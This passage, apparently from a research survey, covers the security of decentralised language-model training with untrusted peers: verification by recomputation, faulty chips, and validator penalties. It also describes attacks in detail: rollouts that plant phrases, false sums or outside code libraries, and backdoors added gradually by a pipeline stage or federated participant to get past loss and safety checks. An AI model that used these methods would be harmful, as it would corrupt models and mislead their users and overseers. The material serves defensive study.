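If the hashes differ, a referee looks for where the two providers first disagreed. Suppose the job has 10,000 steps and each provider saved a hash every 100 steps. The referee compares the two lists and finds the first interval where they differ. The providers repeat those 100 steps and publish a hash after each one, which identifies the first disputed step. They then publish a hash for each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only the first operation whose results differ and sees who was wrong. This takes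 about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde accepts the correct result as long as one provider is honest, so it does not need an honest majority. But it at least doubles the work. With RepOps, training the Llama model this way would take about 3.3 times the usual computing time on A100s and 9.5 times on T4s. Verde also fails if both providers make the same mistake, and Arun and colleagues warn against choosing providers that might collude or suffer related faults. In SETI@home, for example, graphics cards with related faults validated one another's errors.

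Even a perfect referee can establish only that an answer was wrong, so an honest provider with a defective chip would lose the dispute just as a cheating one would.

### Chips that give wrong answers

*Silent data corruption* means that hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Some chips do this all the time and others only under heavy load or at certain temperatures. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek among the companies that have drawn attention to the problem.

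The best-known rates of silent data corruption come from data centres. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about recovery from computer crashes, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54 days, on 16,384 GPUs, so silent corruption caused only about 1.4 per cent of them. The same paper reports that silent corruption affects about one machine in 1,000 across Meta's data centres.

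At the Llama 3 rate, a run with 1,700 GPUs, like Pluralis's, would have one such interruption about every three months. The real rate among volunteers is probably higher, because Meta's figure leaves out unnoticed errors and home computers do not go through a data centre's stress tests. A limited search found no measured rate for volunteers' machines.

To study what the errors look like, Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They used software that made healthy machines give identical results, so any difference came from a fault. In the most detailed comparison, 12 of the 15 machines made errors. On the worst machine, almost 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on others the rate was fewer than one value in a billion. Some of the wrong values were trillions of times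 the correct value.

The effect on whole gradients was much smaller, with an error of at most 5.1 per cent of the true gradient's length. A model trained from scratch on a faulty machine had nearly the same loss as one trained on a healthy machine, although its weights gradually drifted away from the healthy model's. A robust average or a loss test would probably not detect such a peer, but BTARD would detect it through hashes and ban it.

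Faulty machines occasionally did serious damage. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer multiple-choice questions, the loss jumped on several faulty machines. It usually recovered, but on one machine the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the model from the healthy machine got 91 per cent right.

The faults were also irregular, like the errors of a peer that attacks intermittently. One machine worked correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift. Another made errors at every step, but only rarely when the researchers paused it more often, after each part of a step, to compare results, so a check that slows a machine down can hide its faults.

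Peers could catch some of these errors themselves. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes software that watches for corrupted values during training and repeats a suspicious step before updating the weights. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. When the researchers corrupted 100,000 values at a time, it caught 86 per cent of the faults in one model and 78 per cent in another. When they corrupted only ten, it caught just over 40 per cent. After a false alarm, the peer repeats one step and stays in the run. An attacker can switch the software off, but if honest peers used it, fewer of the remaining errors would be accidental.

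### Late and missing updates

Networks usually deal with slow peers by setting a deadline and continuing without anyone who misses it. Gauntlet does this too, and each failure multiplies μ, the peer's record of training on assigned data, by 0.75. If a top peer becomes unreliable, another high-scoring peer takes its place. Lidin and colleagues apply the same penalties to deliberate and accidental failures. They note that peers honestly trying to earn more can also send faulty work.

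This protects the run with little overhead, but it can penalize an honest peer heavily. Suppose a peer has a μ of 0.6 and its connection fails for five rounds, or seven minutes at the first live run's pace. If the validator checks it each time, μ falls to 0.14. μ recovers only when the validator tests the peer's updates against its assigned data. With γ = 0.9, the made-up memory setting from the earlier example, getting back to 0.5 takes about 15 tests. If the run has 200 peers and the validator tests five per round, this recovery takes about 14 hours.

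Gauntlet's cloud timestamps at least show everyone that an update was late. Peers in BTARD have no such evidence when a slice goes missing, so ELIMINATE removes both the sender and the intended receiver.

### How a violation counter treats honest peers

SENTINEL allows some mistakes. Each flag adds one violation to a peer's count, and the verifier bans the peer when the count reaches five. The verifier removes one violation after 100 consecutive clean steps. It bans a peer immediately if a message exceeds the limit by a factor of 100, but an honest machine with a badly defective chip could also send such a message.

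Whether an honest peer survives depends on how often the verifier flags it by mistake. If this happens at random with probability p per step, the chance of 100 clean steps in a row is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

When p is 1 per cent, the next change to a peer's violation count is an addition 63 per cent of the time and a removal 37 per cent of the time, whatever the current count, so the count tends to rise until the verifier bans the peer. When p is 0.1 per cent, the next change is a removal 90 per cent of the time, and the count tends to fall. The count starts tending to rise once p exceeds about 0.7 per cent.

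| False flags per step | Chance of 100 clean steps | Average wait for a false ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 880 steps |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 6,200 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 10 million steps |

Most of SENTINEL's experiments had 4,000 steps with checking, so at 1 per cent it would have banned nearly every honest peer before the end. The table is based on the assumption that the verifier restarts its count of clean steps after removing a violation, which the published algorithm does not specify. If each further clean step removed another violation, an honest peer at 1 per cent would be banned after about 1,500 steps on average, still well within the run.

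*SENTINEL* gives 1 per cent as an example of a limit on false positives, but this is not the p in the table. For each stage and each of the four distances, the appendix defines the false-positive rate as the share of recently accepted messages that would fall outside the current range. A peer must pass four tests for its activations and four for its activation gradients, so it could be flagged more often than any single rate. The definition also leaves out honest messages that the verifier has flagged, because these never enter the list of accepted ones.

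However, the algorithm widens any range that is too narrow, which makes false flags rarer. In the experiment with 256 peers, the target failure rate for honest messages was 1 per cent for each distance. If honest messages had failed each distance test that often, and never two at once, the verifier would have flagged each honest peer in 8 per cent of steps and banned it within about 60 steps. SENTINEL banned few or no honest peers, so it must have flagged them much less often, but the paper does not report how often.

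When attackers flipped the signs of 10 per cent of their activations, SENTINEL banned no honest peers on one dataset but almost as many honest peers as malicious ones on another. The final loss was nearly normal in both cases, so a run can lose many honest volunteers without this showing in the final loss. False bans also weaken the honest majority. If a stage has five honest peers and three malicious ones, two false bans leave three of each.

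Real faults can come in bursts. A graphics card that overheats for ten minutes might get five flags in a row and be permanently banned. An attacker can space out its violations, sending 100 clean messages after each bad one. Its violation count would never go above one, whereas an honest peer flagged at random at almost the same rate would be banned after about 900 steps. The attacker would gain little, because SENTINEL replaces the gradients from every flagged batch, but the attacker could keep wasting other peers' work.

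### Does intent matter?

A wrong gradient does the same damage whether a saboteur or a faulty chip produced it. A run should therefore leave out a suspicious update without waiting for a diagnosis.

Intent matters more in deciding how to treat a peer after an error. An attacker can choose the most harmful direction and learn the limits of the run's defences, so a faulty chip's future errors are probably less dangerous. The threat of losing a deposit may deter an attacker but cannot stop a chip from failing, and it could drive away honest volunteers with old hardware. It makes sense to reserve such penalties for offences that are hard to commit by accident, such as signing two different hashes for the same gradient, though a volunteer could do even this innocently by starting a backup machine with the same key.

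Readmission is harder to get right. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study tests suspect machines, partly by having them train a small model with known results, and returns them to service after repair. A volunteer project could do the same, but an attacker would pass by working honestly during the test, and a chip that fails only under heavy load might pass too. BTARD readmits anyone who completes enough checked work, so a volunteer who has replaced a broken graphics card faces the same probation as an attacker with a new name.

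## Is it safer to let strangers generate training examples than compute gradients?

All the defences so far require a checker to judge long lists of numbers, such as gradients or activations. In reinforcement learning, strangers can instead send rollouts, which are the model's answers as text, while a trusted machine computes the gradients.

### Learning from a group of answers

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common way to train models to reason, has the model answer each question several times. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

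advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

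### Why generating answers suits volunteers

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this kind of training spends most of its time generating rollouts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by the company Prime Intellect in which generation took about 4.5 times as much computation as training. Generation also needs less memory, because a peer that only generates text stores no gradients or optimiser state. These peers don't have to exchange anything with one another, and a slow peer sends fewer answers. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text.

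Most of the data peers transfer is downloads, because they need the latest weights. INTELLECT-2 trained a model with 32 billion weights, and each new version was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach the peers. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection it would have taken 83 minutes, and newer weights would have been out by then.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, shrank these downloads by sending only the weights that had changed. Peers usually run the model with 16-bit weights, which cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. Reinforcement learning uses such small steps that about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next. The method cut a 14-gigabyte download to 140 megabytes, and peers still ended up with exactly the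 right weights. At the same ratio, INTELLECT-2's download would take under a minute at 100 megabits per second.

### A trusted trainer and untrusted peers

In INTELLECT-2, community members generated answers on their own hardware, and Prime Intellect ran the training cluster and the validators. Each step used 256 questions, drawn from 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming tasks, with 16 answers to each question. The answers came from weights at least two steps old, because new weights took time to send out. In earlier tests on a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm.

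The validators accepted or rejected each file of answers that a peer uploaded, and the trainer read only accepted files. A peer whose file was rejected received a penalty and lost its place in the run. To save time, the validators checked random samples of the data, usually within a minute.

They first had to establish that a peer had used the right model. A peer could save memory and time by running a smaller model or rounding the weights more coarsely, and the trainer would then be learning from answers that its own model might not have given. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, present the check that INTELLECT-2 used. It works as follows:

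1. After every 32 tokens, the peer takes the internal values from the model's last layer and picks out the 128 largest. Rounding differences between GPUs affect large values least.
2. It encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.
3. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, as in *VeriLLM*, and finds the 128 largest values itself.
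4. It compares the two sets. Computers store such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and finer digits. The validator rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the finer digits differ too much.

Honest machines with different GPUs or software disagreed on at most 28 exponents. At least 67 differed when a peer secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when it used another model. The check therefore made no errors in the tested settings. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of these results, which makes the lack of errors weaker evidence, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt changes to be much harder to detect. The margin was also small for 8-bit weights, which a volunteer might well use to save memory.

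Validating examples can be up to 100 times as fast as generating them, and in INTELLECT-2, producing the proofs used for validation slowed peers by about 1 per cent.

### What the proof leaves open

A TOPLOC proof shows that the right model has *read* a text, which doesn't mean that it wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a peer could have a cheap model write the answer and then run it once through the right model to get a valid proof. The same trick should work for text that a person wrote. INTELLECT-2 therefore had further checks:

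| Cheat | Check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Using text from a cheaper model | The right model should find most of the tokens likely | A short insertion barely changes the overall pattern |
| Stopping early to save work | The answer must reach the maximum length, or end where the model gives stopping a probability above 0.1 | A peer can still choose among plausible endings |
| Picking easy questions | A formula based on the peer's address, the step and its number of submissions selects the questions | The peer can answer a question many times and submit the answers it prefers |
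| Reporting a false reward | The reward must lie within set bounds | A false reward within the bounds passes |

The gap in the last row looks serious. Peers ran the tests on generated programs themselves, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe no step in which a trusted machine recalculated the rewards. If there was no such step, a peer could have marked wrong answers as right, and training would have reinforced them. A trusted machine could easily recheck maths, mostly by comparing final answers, but to recheck programs it would have to run strangers' code in isolation.

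The trainer itself calculated how likely its model was to produce each token, so peers could not lie about that. It also limited how strongly any one token could affect an update. Jaghouar and colleagues added this limit because standard GRPO has none for tokens in bad answers that become more likely during a step, which had made training unstable. The limit also restricts the effect a malicious answer can have.

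After two weeks of runs, the model scored 78.8 on a 2024 maths competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test and fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. The run shows that strangers can do most of the computation without spoiling the model, although the gains were small. Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe any test with deliberate attackers.

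### Many models learning from one another

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, also built RL Swarm, which has no central trainer. Each peer trains its own model and shares questions and answers with the others as plain text. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, tested the method with eight models of 0.5 billion weights each. Models that learned from four groups of their own answers and four groups from others earned 94 per cent more total reward than models that learned alone. Part of the gain may have come from filtering, because the sharing models could discard uninformative answers and the models that learned alone could not. With two groups of their own and six from others, the models earned less than with an even split and their results fluctuated, partly because weak models' answers held back the better models.

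In a public trial with thousands of volunteers, a model of 0.5 billion weights again benefited from sharing, but a stronger one of 0.6 billion weights did about as well when trained alone. The trial used no filtering, which may explain some of the difference. RL Swarm trains many small models rather than pooling volunteers' computers to train one large model.

Each peer calculates the rewards for the answers it receives, so other peers cannot report false rewards. But in the published design, the sender also supplies the solution to each question, so a malicious peer could apparently send a wrong answer with a false solution that matches it. Amico and colleagues leave the filtering of answers from untrusted peers to future work.

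### Correct answers with unwanted content

A correctly computed reward can still reinforce unwanted text. A maths answer has a long chain of reasoning and a final result, but the scoring program usually checks only the result and the format. If the result is right, GRPO makes every token in the answer more likely, including an advertisement in the middle of the reasoning.

Suppose an attacker supplies 3 of the 12 answers to a hard question. All three are right and contain the same irrelevant phrase, and only one of the nine honest answers is right. The attacker has then supplied three-quarters of the answers that training reinforces. Once eight of the nine honest answers are right, the attacker's share falls to 3 in 11 and the advantage of each right answer drops from 1.41 to 0.30. The attack is therefore strongest early in training or on hard questions.

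Training also reinforces unlikely phrases most strongly. If the model gives a token probability p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a token that the model already gives 99 per cent probability, and nearly 1 for a planted token that it almost never produces.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2026) tested such attacks on groups of four models, one of them malicious. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and learned to solve maths problems directly or by writing programs. The malicious model could influence the others only by sending them text. It had correct solutions to copy, but two of the attacks also worked when it had to guess the answers by majority vote among its own attempts.

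The honest models soon picked up the attacker's habits:

- An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all of their answers after about 40 training steps.
- A false sum appeared in about 90 per cent of the answers where it could occur.
- More than half of their programs loaded an outside code library that an attacker could control.
- Their answers became more than twice as long.

According to the abstract, the attacks reached success rates of up to 100 per cent in as few as 50 steps. They also worked on models with 3 billion weights, though most took longer. An attacker with a small share of the answers failed when all peers answered the same questions, but was nearly as effective as one with a large share when each peer chose its own. This was because the attacker supplied every answer to its own questions and so controlled the average that those answers were compared with.

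### Two defences and the long-answer attack

The robust rules from earlier sections don't help here, because text has no median. Blagoev and colleagues first tried adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. It gave little protection, even though it was at least ten times as large as the one in INTELLECT-2, and it slowed learning from honest examples.

They then had each peer check that every token in an answer was among the 50 that its own model considered most likely at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library but not the false sum, since a weak model might make that mistake itself. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post about the research, gives a detection rate of roughly 20 per cent for the false sums. The check also requires all peers to have the same model, so it suits INTELLECT-2's design better than a swarm of different models.

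The second defence has another language model read each answer and set the reward to zero if something looks wrong. A judge with 14 billion weights let through 3.75 per cent of answers with the irrelevant phrase and 1.5 per cent of those with false sums, but it also rejected a quarter of the correct solutions. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96 per cent of the correct solutions but let through 37 per cent of the answers with the phrase. When the trained model acted as the judge, it learned to approve everything. The researchers did not test attackers who write text to manipulate the judge.

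Both defences missed the attack that makes answers longer. The attacker generated 80 answers to each question with the shared model and submitted the longest correct one. Every token was plausible and nothing in the text was false, but models that learn from such answers cost more to run.

A limit on length would reduce the damage. INTELLECT-2 already set a target length for answers and deducted 0.0003 from the reward for each token above or below it, so an answer 3,300 tokens too long lost about as much as a correct result earned. This works only if the reward is reported honestly.

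As a more complete solution, Blagoev and colleagues suggest making the model's arithmetic identical on every machine, as RepOps does, and publishing the random seed behind each answer. A checker could then confirm every token. Peers would also have to use assigned seeds, because a peer that chose its own could still try 80 and keep the one it liked best. RepOps is slow, and this combination remains untested.

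### How far a trusted trainer solves the problem

Letting strangers generate answers is safer than letting them compute gradients, provided that a trusted machine does the training and recalculates the rewards. The trainer can check each answer before using it, whereas in BTARD false gradients enter the model before anyone checks them. Checking an answer also takes far less work than generating one. Peers can no longer add arbitrary vectors to the weights, which removes the most direct way to plant a backdoor. But as the phrase and the long answers show, a peer can still influence what the model learns through text that passes every correctness test.

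Letting strangers generate training examples in this way leaves control with a central operator. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, peers did about 82 per cent of the computation, but Prime Intellect chose the questions, ran the trainer and validators, and distributed the weights. It could have altered the model or excluded anyone. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that central coordination requires trust and creates single points of failure, and planned to replace it with a peer-to-peer system. The trainer still needed a cluster large enough for 32 billion weights and their optimiser state. The approach also depends on having a capable model to start from, and on tasks that a program can mark.

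### Later runs

Miahi and Belilovsky tested their smaller downloads in a later live run over the public internet. Participants generated answers to maths and programming tasks for 7-billion-weight models, and their work was checked with grail Proof. The run is good evidence that slow connections need not rule out this kind of training, but it was meant to test communication, not resistance to attack.

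Gradient (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, announced Echo-2, a commercial system that spreads reinforcement learning across mixed hardware, and claimed savings of up to 80 per cent. The announcement does not describe a run open to strangers.

Miahi and Belilovsky also developed a way to split the training itself among several machines, which exchange compressed pseudo-gradients. In their largest test, it cut traffic between trainers more than 17-fold compared with DiLoCo and trained the model equally well. This could end the dependence on a single cluster, but if strangers ran the trainers, each trainer would again have to check the others' pseudo-gradients.

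## Can a malicious peer plant a hidden behaviour without being noticed?

The planted phrases and false sums in the last section spread to most of the honest models' answers, so anyone reading the output could have spotted them. A backdoor has no visible effect until an input contains its trigger, such as a particular word.

An attacker planting a backdoor does most of its assigned work properly, because the run has to succeed for anyone to use the model. Test loss rarely helps detect the backdoor, because test texts almost never contain the trigger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper about companies that fine-tune models for clients, concludes that a client cannot detect such a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

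Benchmarks are not much better at revealing backdoors. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, planted simple backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion weights and compared them with cleanly fine-tuned versions. Accuracy on three standard tests mostly stayed about the same. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it changed by −7.5 to +10 points. An organiser might notice a change of that size, but only by comparing the model with a clean copy, which a volunteer run does not have.

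### A backdoor from one stage of a pipeline

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Hail to the Thief*, tested how much a peer could do with only a few layers. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on conversations about finance, split it into four stages and gave an attacker the second. The attacker saw neither the training text nor the model's answers and could not change the other stages, but it had the original public model and knew which layers it would hold.

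The attacker aimed to make the model answer harmful requests whenever they contained the trigger. It computed the necessary change in advance on its own copy of the model, then added it gradually to its layers during the run.

To test the attack, the researchers gave the model harmful requests kept out of training. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. About 80 per cent of the answers were safe without the trigger, much as in a run without an attack, but only 6 per cent were safe with it. The loss on the finance task hardly changed.

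The researchers then gave the model further safety training on examples of good responses to harmful requests. The trigger still worked on about 60 per cent of requests. A cruder attack that made the whole change at the start caused a visible jump in the loss, and the same safety training erased the hidden behaviour.

The experiment covers one small model and one subject. The later safety training was also mild, with a learning rate a tenth of that used for fine-tuning, so stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor. The attacker was the only peer in its stage, so it could edit that part of the model directly. In Pluralis's run, several peers held each stage and averaged their gradients, so an attacker would have had to make its change survive the averaging or send altered weights to new peers.

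### A backdoor from a participant with the whole model

*Ghost in the Cloud*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers runs in which each participant trains the whole model on private data and sends updates to a server. The attacker controls one participant and again wants the model to answer harmful requests that contain a trigger.

The server rejected updates that made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and it tested whether each submitted model would answer harmful questions. Both checks worked against simple attacks. To get past them, the attacker limited how far its training changed the model and included examples of safe answers in the training data, so the submitted model performed normally and refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

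Across three models that already had safety training, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time and the server detected only 7 per cent of malicious updates. The figures vary between versions of the work. The 2025 workshop version of *Ghost in the Cloud* reports over 70 per cent success with "a few attackers" and under 5 per cent detection, and an online summary gives 74 to 93 per cent success.

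### What each defence would notice

We found no published test of a backdoor against BTARD, Gauntlet or SENTINEL themselves, so most of the answers below are inferences from how the defences work.

| Defence | Would it notice a careful backdoor? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robust averaging | Probably not, if the attacker's updates stay within the normal spread | Inference |
| Exact recomputation (BTARD) | Yes, if it checks a step in which the attacker departed from its assigned work | Follows from the design; related methods passed tests |
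| Loss scoring (Gauntlet) | Probably not | Inference; a similar check failed in *Ghost in the Cloud* |
| Stage monitoring (SENTINEL) | Probably not | Inference |

*Robust averaging* limits how far a peer can move the result in one step, but a backdoor, like any small bias, can build up over many steps. Suppose an attacker adds the same small vector to its honest gradient at every step, at right angles to the gradient and a twentieth as long. The gradient it sends is then about 0.1 per cent longer than the honest one and points about three degrees away from it, so clipping would have almost no effect. Momentum would make the repeated push stand out more, though perhaps not enough to be detected.

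Attackers may not need to be this careful when participants have private data, because honest updates then differ so much from one another. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that a server could hardly tell malicious participants from honest ones by comparing their models, even though the attack did not hide its behaviour behind a trigger. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) proposes training a classifier to recognise malicious updates, but such a classifier learns from known attacks and might miss new ones.

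*Loss scoring* fails because the validator's text almost never contains the trigger. The first check in *Ghost in the Cloud*, like Gauntlet's, judges an update by how well the model performs afterwards. Gauntlet also tests whether a peer trained on its assigned data, but an attacker can do that and still plant a backdoor. Gensyn's blog post on the pipeline attack, *Backdoor in the Middle*, warns that verification based on learning progress "may not provide any security". Gensyn has an interest in this conclusion because it develops Verde and RepOps, which rely on exact recomputation, but the two experiments support it.

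*Stage monitoring* compares a peer's messages with that stage's recent average. In the attack on the pipeline, the model still performed normally on the finance task, which suggests that the attacker's activations looked fairly normal. If the attacker's messages drifted slowly, SENTINEL's average would also move with them. The largest difference would appear on inputs with the trigger, and the attacker can keep those out of the run.

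*Recomputation* can catch a malicious change to a gradient regardless of the change's size or its effect on the model. In BTARD, a public seed determines each peer's examples, so a checker can recompute the peer's gradient and compare hashes. Even a tiny addition to the gradient produces a different hash.

Recomputation can reveal a backdoor even when honest results don't match exactly. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a client has several cloud providers run the same randomly chosen segments of a training job, then compares the models they return. Honest providers' models differ slightly because of randomness in training, but a model from a provider that is also training a backdoor differs more. When half of the providers were malicious and each planted a different backdoor, the method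 identified 99.6 per cent of the malicious providers. It assumes that providers don't collude, since two that planted the same backdoor would return similar models.

In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) save time by recalculating only the last layers of the model after each training step. They tested this by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. For most of them, checking the final layer revealed attacks that poisoned only a tenth of the examples in a batch, but one model required checking more layers. A check took as little as a third of the time of a training step. But the checker needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the check became less reliable when the trainer took several steps between checks, as peers do in DiLoCo and SparseLoCo.

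### Where recomputation falls short

Spot checks may not catch an attacker before the backdoor is planted. If an honest validator has a 1 per cent chance of checking any given step of the attacker's work, an attacker who needs 100 false gradients has a 37 per cent chance of sending them all undetected, while one who needs 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The gradual approach that kept the loss normal in the pipeline attack would therefore be risky if validators recomputed a sample of the steps. The number of false gradients needed to plant a backdoor in a large model is unknown.

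Even a late check is useful because, unlike loss scoring, it reveals that there was an attack and who was responsible. The honest peers can then return to a copy of the model saved before the attacker joined, although they lose all the training since.

Recomputation also can't detect poisoned data, because it can only confirm that a peer did its assigned work. If the assigned text contains examples that teach a backdoor, honest peers will plant it themselves and pass every check. An attacker who can get text into the dataset doesn't have to join the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* gives the example of an employee who adds such text before training and deletes it afterwards. Publishing a hash of the dataset in advance would expose the deletion, but somebody would still have to find the poisoned text.

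Jia and colleagues also note that in extreme cases an attacker can plant a backdoor just by changing the order of clean examples. BTARD prevents this because its peers jointly draw the random seed. A peer that trains alone for many steps could choose its own order unless the protocol prescribes one and somebody checks that the peer follows it.

### Do backdoors fade during training?

A common reply is that honest peers' training will gradually erase a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026), by the *PoTS* team, builds a defence on this effect, citing earlier studies in which clean training removed backdoors.

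Seddik and colleagues model training in which an owner picks one trainer at random for each step. The attacker needs a certain number of poisoned steps to plant the backdoor, and enough honest steps afterwards will remove it. How hard it is to plant depends on what honest steps do to an unfinished backdoor. Suppose the attacker controls a quarter of the trainers and needs ten poisoned steps. If honest steps leave its progress intact, it finishes after 40 steps on average. If a single honest step wipes out its progress, it must be picked ten times in a row, which takes about 1.4 million steps on average. Seddik and colleagues treat these as the best and worst cases for the attacker. The pipeline attack was closer to the best case, since its small changes added up even though ordinary fine-tuning continued between them.

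Their full defence adds random checks and picks trainers less often once a check has caught them. They prove that the attacker's chance of success then falls towards zero, and in their experiments the defence strongly suppressed backdoors while checking only 10 per cent of steps. Fading makes the checks more effective, because an attacker who has to keep renewing a backdoor gives the owner more chances to catch it.

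The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. Otherwise it could wait and poison the last few steps, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade. Keeping the end secret would be difficult in an open run because peers that train locally usually need the learning rate schedule, and the rate often falls as the end approaches.

Peers in most open runs also contribute to every round, whereas this model has one trainer per step. Suppose honest training removes 1 per cent of a backdoor's strength each round and the attacker adds 0.02. The strength then levels off at 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. If the trigger works at any strength above 1, it will keep working while the attacker stays, and for another 69 rounds after a ban. These numbers are invented, but whatever the rate of fading, an attacker who is still contributing at the end has less need for a lasting backdoor.

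### Can anyone remove a backdoor afterwards?

An organiser could also clean the finished model. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, the server uses the language model at hand to generate safe answers and then fine-tunes the model on them. The attack in that paper made the model unsafe in general, so the safe answers could correct the unwanted behaviour directly. But a backdoored model already answers safely when the trigger is absent, so the same examples have much less to correct. This may be why safety training left most of the pipeline backdoor in place. *PoTS* cites 2024 evidence that backdoors in language models can survive safety training.

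If organisers knew the trigger, they could train the model to ignore it, but finding it is hard. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because a model also responds to many harmless instructions that work like triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish. In their tests, the defender knew the attacker's aim and had the model's weights, but two methods that search for inputs that set off the unwanted behaviour never recovered the planted trigger, because they found other ways to make the model misbehave. The best method recovered it 42 per cent of the time.

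Those backdoors were simple, and some used a single token as the trigger. A defender can try every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, but there are about two quadrillion three-token sequences, too many to try. The researchers also found that many tokens besides the planted one made the backdoored models answer harmful requests. A defender could treat this as a warning sign, though a more careful attacker might avoid producing it.

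Two proposals from June 2026, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, try to remove backdoors without finding the trigger. In the first, the defender plants a backdoor on purpose and uses the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one. An organiser with enough trusted hardware to fine-tune the finished model could try such methods, but without the trigger it would be hard to confirm that the backdoor was gone.

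### From fine-tuning to open pre-training

Both demonstrations involved fine-tuning existing, fairly small models. A limited search found no published case, in an experiment or a live run, of a peer planting a backdoor during open pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The lack of known cases in live runs is weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor would have no visible effect until someone used the trigger.

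Pre-training lasts far longer than these experiments, which could help either the attacker plant a backdoor or honest peers remove it. The backdoor used in both experiments would also be harder to plant during pre-training, because it switches off refusals, and a model usually learns to refuse harmful requests only after pre-training.

Switching off refusals may not be the most serious threat. When a model's weights are public, anyone who wants harmful answers can retrain their own copy to give them. A backdoor that adds security holes to code or favours one company's products would be more dangerous, because it would harm people who use the model in good faith. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors that changed the sentiment of a model's answers, and one that made a model classify code as safe. They fine-tuned whole models themselves, so their experiments do not show that a single peer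 in an open run could do the same.

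## Who was let into the large internet runs, and what guarded them?

Several companies have trained large models over the internet since 2024, and most call their runs decentralised. Some mean that strangers could join, while others mean only that the machines were far apart. A run tests a defence against malicious peers only if strangers can join, and they could join four of the seven runs below.

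| Run | Model and text | Peers | Who could join | Main safeguard | Trusted parts | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 servers at once | Approved sponsors | Approval | All peers | Unreliable connections |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion weights, 1.2 trillion tokens | No figure found | Approved participants | Approval | All peers | None found |
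| IOTA launch, June 2025 | 15 billion weights planned | No figure found | Anyone | Recomputation, in the published design | Orchestrator, validators | Collapsed after overload and attacks |
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion weights, 36.6 billion tokens | 303 participants | Anyone the software admitted | Check of peers' code | Authorizer | Averaging often failed |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | 16.9 contributing on average | Anyone, with 8 B200 GPUs expected | Gauntlet, limits on update length | Leading validator, cloud storage | Fewer peers than planned |
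| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | About 60 volunteer machines at once | Anyone with suitable hardware, while places lasted | Check of peers' code, signed passes | Authorizer, first and last stages, averaging | Many volunteers left at once |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion weights, 1.1 billion tokens | 48 GPUs | No outsiders | None needed | All peers | Slow uploads |

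### Approved peers in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

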